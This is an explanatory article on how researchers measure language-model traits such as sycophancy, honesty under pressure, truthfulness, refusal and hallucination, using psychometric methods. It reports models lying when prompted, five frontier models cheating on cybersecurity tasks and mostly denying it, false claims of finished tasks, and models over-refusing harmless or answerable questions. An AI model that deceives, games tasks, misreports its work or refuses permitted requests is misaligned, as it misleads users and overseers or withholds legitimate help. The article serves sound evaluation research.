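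Studies of models' internal activity suggest that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found distinct patterns of activity for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without affecting the others. Models that show more of one behaviour could still tend to show more of the others, because a developer may train for or against all of them at once.

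### Several tests on the same models

The most direct evidence would come from giving many models several tests of sycophancy and updating, then correlating the scores. Few studies do anything close to this. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the four tests in Syco-bench correlate below 0.3 with one another. The tests measure whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute, mirrors the user's views, judges an idea differently depending on whose it is, and accepts delusions. Correlations this low could mean that the tests measure different tendencies, but unreliable tests would also produce them.

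In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same three open models on three benchmarks at successive stages of training. The table shows how the scores changed between the base model and the finished one. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer when challenged | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
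| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

Over this training as a whole, all three models became better at defending right answers but also more inclined to agree with users' opinions and spare their feelings. A single sycophancy score would hide that difference. Some of the difference may come from the base models, which often produce incoherent replies that the researchers had to filter out. OLMo 3's scores rose on all three tests between the first round of instruction training and the finished model, so the scores sometimes move in the same direction. Three models are too few to show whether a model that ranks high on one test tends to rank high on another.

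None of these studies compares how a varied set of models responds to good evidence with how the same models respond to bare disagreement. Without that comparison, a buyer can't tell from a low sycophancy score whether a model will listen to a good argument. Researchers could test several dozen models under both conditions in two unrelated subjects, using fresh conversations because earlier messages can change sycophancy. They would then check whether, among models of equal ability, a model's response to evidence in one subject predicts its response to evidence in the other, and do the same for bare disagreement.

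## Measuring honesty and testing what it groups with

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would find out. In some tests, the children marked their own papers with an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied the original answers. In others, they reported their own athletic scores or handled coins they could easily keep. The researchers later asked them in a questionnaire whether they had cheated, which gave them a chance to lie.

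Hartshorne and May found only a weak tendency for the children who changed their answers to also inflate their athletic scores and deny cheating. Single tests of deception correlated with one another at about 0.23 on average, lower than would be expected if honesty were a strong general trait. In *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–1930), they concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

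Later psychologists were less sceptical, because a single act is a noisy measure. If tests correlate at 0.23, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a set of ten a reliability of 10 × 0.23 / (1 + 9 × 0.23) = 0.75. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the data using only the more reliable tests and found that one shared dimension accounted for roughly 40% of the variation. Philippe Rushton and colleagues argued in 1983 that averaging over many situations reveals a good deal of consistency that is hard to see in single tests. A child's average over many tests was fairly stable, even though one copied answer was a poor guide to whether the child would keep a coin. An evaluator of language models needs to know both how repeatable a model's average is and how well its behaviour in one kind of situation predicts its behaviour in another.

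### Separating honesty from truthfulness

Suppose a model says that a certain phone isn't waterproof whenever it is asked neutrally. If the same model writes an advertisement promising that the phone is waterproof, it is being dishonest, even if the phone turns out to be waterproof and the advertisement is true. A second model that says everywhere that the phone is waterproof is honest, even if it is wrong.

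A test that only compares statements with the facts gives the same score to the first model's lie and the second model's mistake, and it tends to reward knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, summarised each model's ability by the first principal component of its scores on ability benchmarks, then checked which safety scores correlated with it. Brier scores and scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, improved closely with ability. Calibration error based on bins was much less closely related to ability, and sycophancy scores did not improve with it. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

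Those results describe the models of 2024, and such relationships can change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than small ones because they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger models later reversed the trend. The finding about binned calibration error also did not hold in every study. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons of model pairs, more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error.

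### How MASK establishes a belief

Many of the same researchers then built a test that compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%".

To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on that item. In a separate conversation, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. For example, a system prompt might tell it to act as press officer for a politician who claims to have ended poverty, and a user might ask for a press release.

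A language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the two positions. The example counts as a lie if they differ and as honest if they match. It counts as neither if the tested model avoided taking a position under pressure or had no belief to begin with. The main honesty score is the share of examples on which the tested model did not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs both raise it.

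To check this procedure, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked it whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases that the test had marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie.

They also found some convergent evidence by asking models for their preferences among outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that preferred the honest acts more strongly lied less often under pressure, with a correlation of −0.52. But a developer that trains a model hard against dishonesty would probably change both its preferences and its behaviour, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

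### Why accuracy rose with scale and honesty did not

Ren and colleagues compared the accuracy and honesty scores of 27 models with the amount of computation used to train them. Accuracy, meaning the share of propositions on which a model's belief was correct, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with computation, while honesty had a correlation of −0.60. Larger models have more correct beliefs, but a model can still write a claim that contradicts its belief when a prompt rewards it. Whether it does depends more on how the developer trained it to respond than on how accurate its beliefs are.

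Part of the decline in honesty comes from the scoring, because small models often have no consistent belief, so fewer of their answers can count as lies. The table uses the published scores of four Qwen2.5 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column counts only examples where the model had a belief and took a position.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as share of clear positions |
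|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.8% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

The smallest Qwen model is the most honest of the five by the main score, at 84.6%, but it lied in about half the cases where it took a clear position. The largest Qwen model lied three times as often as the smallest overall, but only 1.4 times as often when it took a clear position.

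The same thing happens across all 32 models in the published results. Accuracy correlates at 0.70 with the rate of lying, but also at 0.21 with the rate of explicit honesty, because more accurate models more often have a belief and state a position. Counting lies as a share of clear positions lowers the correlation between accuracy and lying to 0.54. Ren and colleagues similarly removed items on which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation between honesty and computation weakened but did not disappear. In a footnote to a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls.

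A single run also understates how often pressure can produce a lie. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples when the researchers ran each pressure prompt once, and lied at least once on 63.0% when they ran each prompt ten times. Whether the model lies is partly a matter of chance for many prompts, so evaluators should average over repeated runs.

### Newer scores

Later models' honesty scores cover a much wider range, from about 42% to 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3%, while GPT-4.5 Preview scored 56.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. Scores also vary with a model's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without extended reasoning and 82.1% with it, a difference well outside the margin of error.

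The correlation between honesty and ability has also changed sign. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, compares leaderboard scores with three ability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each. The correlations were 0.52 with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 0.47 with LiveBench's mixed tasks, and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The 95% interval for the last includes zero. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its ability, raised all three correlations.

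Differences between the two sets of models could explain the reversal. The 27 earlier models included many small ones without firm beliefs. The newer set has more large commercial models, and some of their developers may have trained them specifically to resist this kind of pressure. Either way, the honesty score isn't simply another measure of ability. But an evaluator who wants to control for ability will need to do so within each set, because a correction based on the older models would adjust the newer scores in the wrong direction.

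A high score on this test may not predict other kinds of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored lower on MASK than any other Claude model released since Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises earlier results, in which Mythos Preview scored 95.4%. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning identified the claims as false but described them as "low-harm".

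Anthropic also tested the model in an automated audit, in which other models ran about 4,100 investigations of its behaviour. It was somewhat more honest than earlier models in this audit. It falsely claimed to have finished a task less often, and it was less sycophantic. On this evidence, Mythos 5.1 would be a better choice than its predecessors for a user who wants accurate reports on finished work, but not for a company worried about disinformation. The ranking depends on the situation, as it did for the children Hartshorne and May studied.

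The conflict might also come from what MASK measures. A model that writes a false story on request is following instructions as well as contradicting its beliefs. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories openly ask the model to take a position against its belief, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. A model that refuses most questionable requests would score well on those prompts, whether or not it tends to be honest.

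The UK's AI Security Institute ran a closer match to the schoolroom tests, giving five frontier models a chance to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Whether a model cheated at all does not distinguish these five, but the rates at which they cheat and then deny it might. An evaluator could correlate those rates with MASK scores over a larger set of models.

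MASK has six types of scenario, including invented statistics, half-finished drafts that contain falsehoods, and requests to repeat an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues found that, averaged over models, no single type accounted for most of the lies. To test for a general trait, one would instead correlate the models' rates of lying between the six types. Hartshorne and May did the equivalent with children.

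### Lies that most tests would miss

MASK covers only false statements. A seller who knows that a phone isn't waterproof could also mislead a customer by not mentioning it, or by truthfully saying that "many customers use it at the beach". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call these three methods fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. They classified 50 deception benchmarks by method, subject and who is deceived.

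All 50 benchmarks test fabrication. Only nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion (statements that are true but misleading), though not as their main subject. The intended victim is a user in 76% of the benchmarks, an evaluator in 16%, and the developer or the training process in 6%. Omission is hard to test because the designer has to specify what the model should have mentioned, and testing pragmatic distortion requires judging what a reader would infer.

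Messick called this fault construct underrepresentation. If a factor analysis of honesty benchmarks found one strong factor, that factor could reflect only how often models make false statements. A model that scored well on it might still mislead people in ways the tests didn't cover.

Shi and colleagues also define deception more broadly than lying, as any output that systematically causes false beliefs, whether or not the model has a goal. By this definition, a false claim that a supplement treats anxiety is deceptive whether the model lacks the facts, agrees with a user despite having the facts, or makes the claim to keep the user engaged. The output is the same in all three cases, but only the first case is compatible with honesty as MASK measures it. They recommend that new benchmarks separate ability from honesty, as MASK does, and vary whether a lie would serve the model's apparent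 interests.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of what truthfulness groups with. It uses responses from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and gives truthful answers.

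They first gave each model one score per benchmark using item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes account of differences between items:

P(rewarded response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates models above and below that difficulty. A model with θ equal to b has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded response. If θ is one unit above b and a is 1.5, the chance is 82%.

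The researchers ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every retained item. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). Two factors accounted for 69% (CFI 0.88), and three accounted for 77% (CFI 0.97). The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Refusal strictness has the clearest meaning. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of its tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An average safety score would hide this, and refusing more of everything could raise a model's average. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

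That result is evidence against a single trait of "safety" or "good behaviour". Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did not assume such a trait in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They fitted a separate dimension to each of six safety benchmarks and considered validating one benchmark against another ill-posed, because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

### Whether the factors are traits

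Fonseca Rivera and colleagues name three factors, but the number is uncertain. One version of parallel analysis keeps three factors and another keeps two. When the researchers fitted a model directly to the items, the Bayesian information criterion favoured two dimensions. Predictions for models left out of the fitting improved greatly with the second dimension, about half as much with the third, and much less with a fourth. RMSEA never reached a good value. The researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two factors, and they describe the names as summaries that still need validation.

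If there are only two factors, refusal strictness and contextual harm are the most likely to merge, since they correlate at 0.65. Truthfulness would probably remain separate, but it isn't clear what that factor measures. It rests on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52. When a factor has only two tests and is uncorrelated with the other factors, the data determine only the product of its two loadings. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 would fit as well as 0.90 and 0.58. Contextual harm also rests on two benchmarks.

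The table lists what each benchmark tests, how the researchers scored it, and where it ended up.

| Benchmark | Rewards | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model trained as a judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
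| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Automatic classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |

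The factors group the benchmarks by how they were scored. All four benchmarks in the first group used language models as judges. The two in the second used string matching, which looks for set phrases such as "I cannot", and the two in the third used other automatic programs. This is an inference from the published tables, not a finding of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark that is scored the same way, and Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA. If content alone determined the groups, those five would probably be together. Differences in scoring could separate them if, for example, some models refuse in unusual words that a language-model judge recognises but string matching misses.

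Eight benchmarks can be divided into groups of four, two and two in 210 ways, so an exact match with the scoring would be unlikely by chance. But that figure overstates the evidence, because the classifier and the similarity measure are different programs that were grouped as "other automatic scorers" only after the factors were known. Differences in difficulty could also separate benchmarks with the same content. Scoring is also unlikely to explain the first factor entirely, since real differences in how readily models refuse would produce the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard.

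The correlation of 0.01 is between two factors, and individual benchmarks from those factors can still be correlated. For example, AHB, which belongs to the refusal strictness factor, correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. The eight benchmarks also include no test of general ability, which has correlated with TruthfulQA scores in the past, and no test of honesty under pressure. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether honesty correlates with truthfulness, refusal or neither.

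### A matrix that would settle it

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix addresses this problem. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the scores. If the measures have convergent and discriminant validity, scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, even when the same method produced them.

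The following matrix is an invented example in which researchers gave many models two separate sets of questions on each of three properties: refusal, truthfulness and honesty under pressure. They scored one set by string matching (S) and the other with a language-model judge (J). The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Refusal S | Truthfulness S | Honesty S | Refusal J | Truthfulness J | Honesty J |
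|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal S | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Truthfulness S | 0.16 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Honesty S | 0.22 | 0.35 | (0.85) | | | |
| Refusal J | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.06 | (0.85) | | |
| Truthfulness J | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.16 | (0.85) | |
| Honesty J | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The three correlations of 0.64 are between scores for the same property by different scoring methods. They are much higher than the correlations between different properties, which reach at most 0.19 when the scoring methods differ and 0.35 when they are the same. In this invented case, the three properties are real and mostly distinct. Sharing a scoring method adds 0.16 to every correlation between two different properties, so an analyst who used only one method would overestimate how much honesty and truthfulness have in common.

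If scoring had created the groups, the correlations between different scorings of the same property might fall from 0.64 to 0.10, while different properties scored the same way might correlate at 0.60. We can't tell from the published analysis whether this happened, because each benchmark was scored in only one way, which leaves the cells for different scorings of the same property empty.

Researchers could fill many of them without running the models again, by applying every suitable scoring method to the responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues already collected. Scoring the same responses twice would somewhat inflate the agreement between the scores, since both would share the chance variation in those responses. But if AdvBench grouped with the other refusal tests once a language-model judge scored it, the scoring method would be the likely reason it had stood apart.

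To learn whether honesty is a general trait, researchers would need to test models in different situations. One set of tests could use a system prompt to pressure the model to lie, as MASK does, and another could check whether a model admits that it failed or cheated on a task. Researchers would also need an ability score for each model, to rule out general ability as the explanation for any agreement between the tests.

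## Predicting a model's behaviour on new tasks

Predicting behaviour on a task left out of the analysis is the strictest test of a trait for someone who only observes models and doesn't retrain them, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Correlations and factors describe scores that researchers have already seen, and with enough tests and scoring methods, an analyst can usually find some trait that fits and name it afterwards. Prediction is also close to what a buyer needs, since the buyer has scores on old tasks and wants to know how a model will behave on a new one.

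### Holding out a task and a family

Suppose an evaluator has given 60 models from 12 families six tests, each with its own subject and format, and recorded how often each model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. To find out whether restraint is a general trait, the evaluator can take these steps:

1. Set aside one test, such as medicine, and one family, such as every Gemini model.
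2. Use the other five tests and 11 families to fit a baseline, which predicts how often a model guesses on a test from its general ability, its developer and the test's difficulty.
3. Fit a second version that also uses the model's restraint score, averaged over the tests other than the one it is predicting.
4. Use both versions to predict how often the omitted models guess on the omitted test.
5. Repeat this for every combination of test and family, and compare the errors of the two versions.

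The evaluator must still calculate restraint scores for the omitted models, using the five tests that were kept. The evaluator must also estimate the omitted test's difficulty from another source, such as expert ratings or the accuracy of older models. When a developer's only family is left out, the baseline must treat that developer as average.

Holding out only some questions from each test would make prediction much too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) on public and private questions, and the two correlate at 0.991. That is excellent reliability, but both sets use the same format and scoring. Holding out single models would also make prediction too easy, because much of a model's result could be predicted from those of its close relatives. Kearns's predictions of ability scores were easier in another way, since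 they used other models' results on the held-out subtask.

### Judging a gain from 0.40 to 0.43

Suppose the baseline explains 40% of the variance in guessing rates, and adding the restraint score raises this to 43%. The unexplained share falls from 60% to 57%. If guessing rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical prediction error shrinks from about 7.7 points to 7.5.

A gain of 0.03 in explained variance is stronger evidence of a real improvement on held-out data than on the data used for fitting. On the fitting data, an extra predictor can never lower the explained variance. With one result for each of the 60 models and ten predictors in the baseline, a column of random numbers would add 0.60 / 49 = 0.012 on average, and it would add 0.03 or more about 12% of the time. On held-out data, a useless predictor usually makes the predictions slightly worse.

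The gain could still be luck. The procedure yields 360 predictions, one for each model on each test, and the gain would look highly significant in a standard test that treated them as independent. But they aren't independent, because they come from only 12 families and six tests. The evaluator should resample whole families to get an interval for the gain. An interval of 0.01 to 0.05 would support a real effect, but one of −0.02 to 0.08 would not, because it includes zero. Calculating the gain separately for each family and each test also helps, because a single unusual family can produce all of it.

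Next, the evaluator can shuffle the restraint scores among models of similar ability from the same developer and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled scores do as well as the real ones, the gain doesn't come from anything particular to each model. The evaluator can also try a second measure of ability, in case noise in the first produced the gain.

A gain can pass all these checks and still be of little use. Reducing the typical error by 0.2 points would rarely change which model a buyer picks. It would matter more as a sign that a longer, less noisy restraint test might predict better.

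### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

The baseline and the restraint score in this example are linear, so more restraint always means fewer wrong guesses. But a model that declines every question never guesses wrongly and is useless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure tendencies like restraint, which it calls propensities. More ability doesn't hurt, but a propensity that is too strong or too weak can cause failure.

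One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15 against $10 and $5. A model that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion inside a band:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

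Here θ is the model's position and a sets the sharpness, as in the item response formula for the safety benchmarks, while l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first σ is small when θ is well below the band, and the second is small when θ is well above it. The constant A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the slope steeper when the band is narrow, so that the chance stays close to 50% at each limit.

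In the example, the band runs from −3 to 1, and the adjustment for width raises the basic slope from 1 to 1.65. A model at −1 is then certain to choose well, but the chance falls to 54% at 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability, in which a higher θ always helps.

A model's θ is estimated from its successes and failures on questions whose bands another language model, GPT-4.1, has already rated. The estimate is the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable.

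### Answering beyond one's knowledge

One of the four propensities they tested is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. A model with a high value answers when it doesn't know, while a model with a low value holds back, sometimes even when it does know. This propensity is close to the confidence threshold that Moran and Whiting measured, except that both ends of its scale represent failures.

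*Know2Guess* (2026), a test of when models abstain, includes examples of models that abstain too often and too rarely. Qwen3-8B scored perfectly on abstaining when it should, but it also declined 36.0% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11.3% of the questions that called for abstention. Mistral Small 3.2 came closer to a useful balance. It scored 93.9% on abstaining when it should and declined 3.6% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

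Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured ultracrepidarianism and the other three propensities with about 250 three-option questions each, which they made easy so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. They tested 12 models with seven system prompts, which requested levels of the propensity from −3 to +3, and once without these prompts. Without them, the models' ultracrepidarianism ranged only from −0.71 to 0.64. With them, the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.89 or more in 11 of the 12 models.

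That is good evidence that the score responds to what it is supposed to measure. It is weaker evidence of a trait because, as with instructed open-mindedness, the result partly reflects how well a model follows instructions.

### What the propensity ratings predicted

The researchers then tried to predict which questions a model would get right. They used 360 questions, each with a passage, and half of the questions couldn't be answered from the passage. They made the predictions with a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. For the baseline, they gave it ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities.

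| Level requested in the prompt | AUROC, abilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (holds back) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (overreaches) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by nearly 0.02 at each level. The other three ratings, for risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue, added almost nothing or made things worse. This is reassuring, since a preference for red should not affect whether a model spots an unanswerable question. But when the nine models were scored separately at each of the three levels, the ultracrepidarianism rating helped in only 18 of 27 cases and hurt in eight.

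All of these questions came from one pool, so the researchers also tried six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including the SAT, the LSAT and a civil service exam. They left out each benchmark in turn, trained the forecast on the other five, and tested it on 12 models. Adding ratings for three propensities raised the average AUROC by 0.019 and improved the forecast for ten of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). This means the forecast ranked a right answer above a wrong one about two more times in every hundred. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily be chance.

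The gain appears mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks, as one would hope with a general property. But the ratings in these forecasts describe the questions, not the models. They indicate, for example, how strongly a question encourages overreach, and the random forest learned the usual outcomes for such questions. The predictors did not include each model's estimated θ. The result therefore doesn't show that a model that overreaches on one test will overreach on another, as a trait would require. It supports only part of the researchers' claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks.

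The significance test also treats the 12 models as independent, although they belong to four families, and the analysis never held out a family. The content of the ratings may not matter either, since any three extra descriptions of a question might improve a forecast on an unfamiliar benchmark. A comparison with three irrelevant ratings would settle that. The researchers could use their existing data to test for a trait more directly, by checking whether a model's unprompted θ predicts how often it answers the unanswerable questions, after accounting for its ability.

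### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method from four propensities to 28. These include risk aversion, the Big Five traits, altruism, the need for power, and ten values such as tradition and security. The closest to calibration is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge, which accounts for 252 of the 8,376 questions. Honesty and sycophancy are not on the list.

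GPT-4o wrote each question to separate two neighbouring levels of a propensity. GPT-5.1 then rated which levels would lead to the right answer, without seeing which levels the question was meant for. The range it gave matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level of the intended ends for 83.2%.

Agreement was worst on questions meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one, where only about 8% of the ranges matched exactly. This could be a problem in practice, because all 12 models in the earlier study were within one level of neutral on ultracrepidarianism when not prompted to behave otherwise. Telling ordinary models apart would therefore depend mostly on these questions.

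Every intended range also extends to one end of the scale, so each question was designed to test for either too much or too little of a propensity, but not both. To test for both, an evaluator has to combine the two kinds of question.

Romero and colleagues checked only whether the two language models agreed about the questions. Both models used the same written descriptions of each propensity, so they could agree and both be wrong. The researchers have not yet scored any model with the battery, and they expect its usefulness to depend on how well it predicts behaviour.

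### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The leading models of autumn 2026 are a test case because they differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

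General ability can't explain much of this, since Carbon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 59, 58 and 57 on the overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026). Not hallucinating makes up 5% of that index, so an evaluator would need to adjust the index before using it as a baseline. That component raises Carbon's score by about two points relative to the other two, and without it all three would still be within a point or so of each other.

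Effort settings are harder to rule out. The Gemini models ran at "high" effort and the others at "max", but these labels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon at "high" averages 62,000 output tokens per task on the overall index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra at "max". But more reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a model guess less, because Opus 5.5 produced more tokens than Carbon (173,000 against 123,000 on a later version of the index) and guessed far more often.

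A model's rate also depends on the questions. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Argon had given wrong answers to only about 7.5% of all the original questions, so a modest number of faulty questions could have accounted for much of its rate.

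### Earlier models from the same developers

If restraint were a general trait of a developer's models, the previous model's rate should predict the next one's. The table lists the published rates, with a dash where the sources used here give no figure.

| Developer | Model | Original questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 88% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | – |
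| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 81% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 64% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17% | – |

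Google went from having the worst rate of the three largest developers to having the best. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's rate then fell by 38 points. OpenAI's rate fell by 41 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). xAI's rate fell by 47 points between the Grok 4 that Jackson and colleagues tested and the version of Grok 4.20 that led Artificial Analysis' ranking in April.

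The rates vary much less within a generation. The four GPT-6 models in the table all fall between 50% and 59%, and the two Gemini 4 models between 4% and 15%. Using GPT-6 Astra's rate to predict GPT-6.2 Astra's would have been off by nine points, while using GPT-5.6 Sol's to predict GPT-6 Astra's would have been off by 41. Testing predictions on one held-out model while keeping others from its generation would therefore make prediction look much easier than it is for a new generation. Whatever this rate measures, it is specific to a generation of models, and a developer can change it within months.

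A lower hallucination rate can also mean fewer right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got about 55% of the original questions right and 22.5% wrong, while Argon got 50% right and 7.5% wrong. If the two models knew the same things, Argon gave up one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. That is good for a doctor looking up a dose, but perhaps bad for someone brainstorming team names. The hallucination rate alone can't show whether a model withholds too many right answers, because it counts only the questions the model failed to get right.

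### Other tests of the same tendency

For older models, the tests agree to some extent. Moran and Whiting found that Gemini models were the most overconfident about whether they could answer. In Cacioli's battery, four of the five models that almost never withdrew an answer were also Gemini models. Both results are consistent with the high rate of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though the studies used different versions of Gemini. However, these results would have predicted Gemini 4's behaviour poorly.

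For the newer models, the available comparison covers only two, both from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the company revised the figures from its own hallucination measure after launch, from 4.2% to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra does better than Sol before and after the revision, as it does on AA-Omniscience. But two models would come out in the same order on both tests half the time by chance, and the comparison includes no Gemini or Claude model. The comparison doesn't show whether the range from 4% to 59% would reappear on another test.

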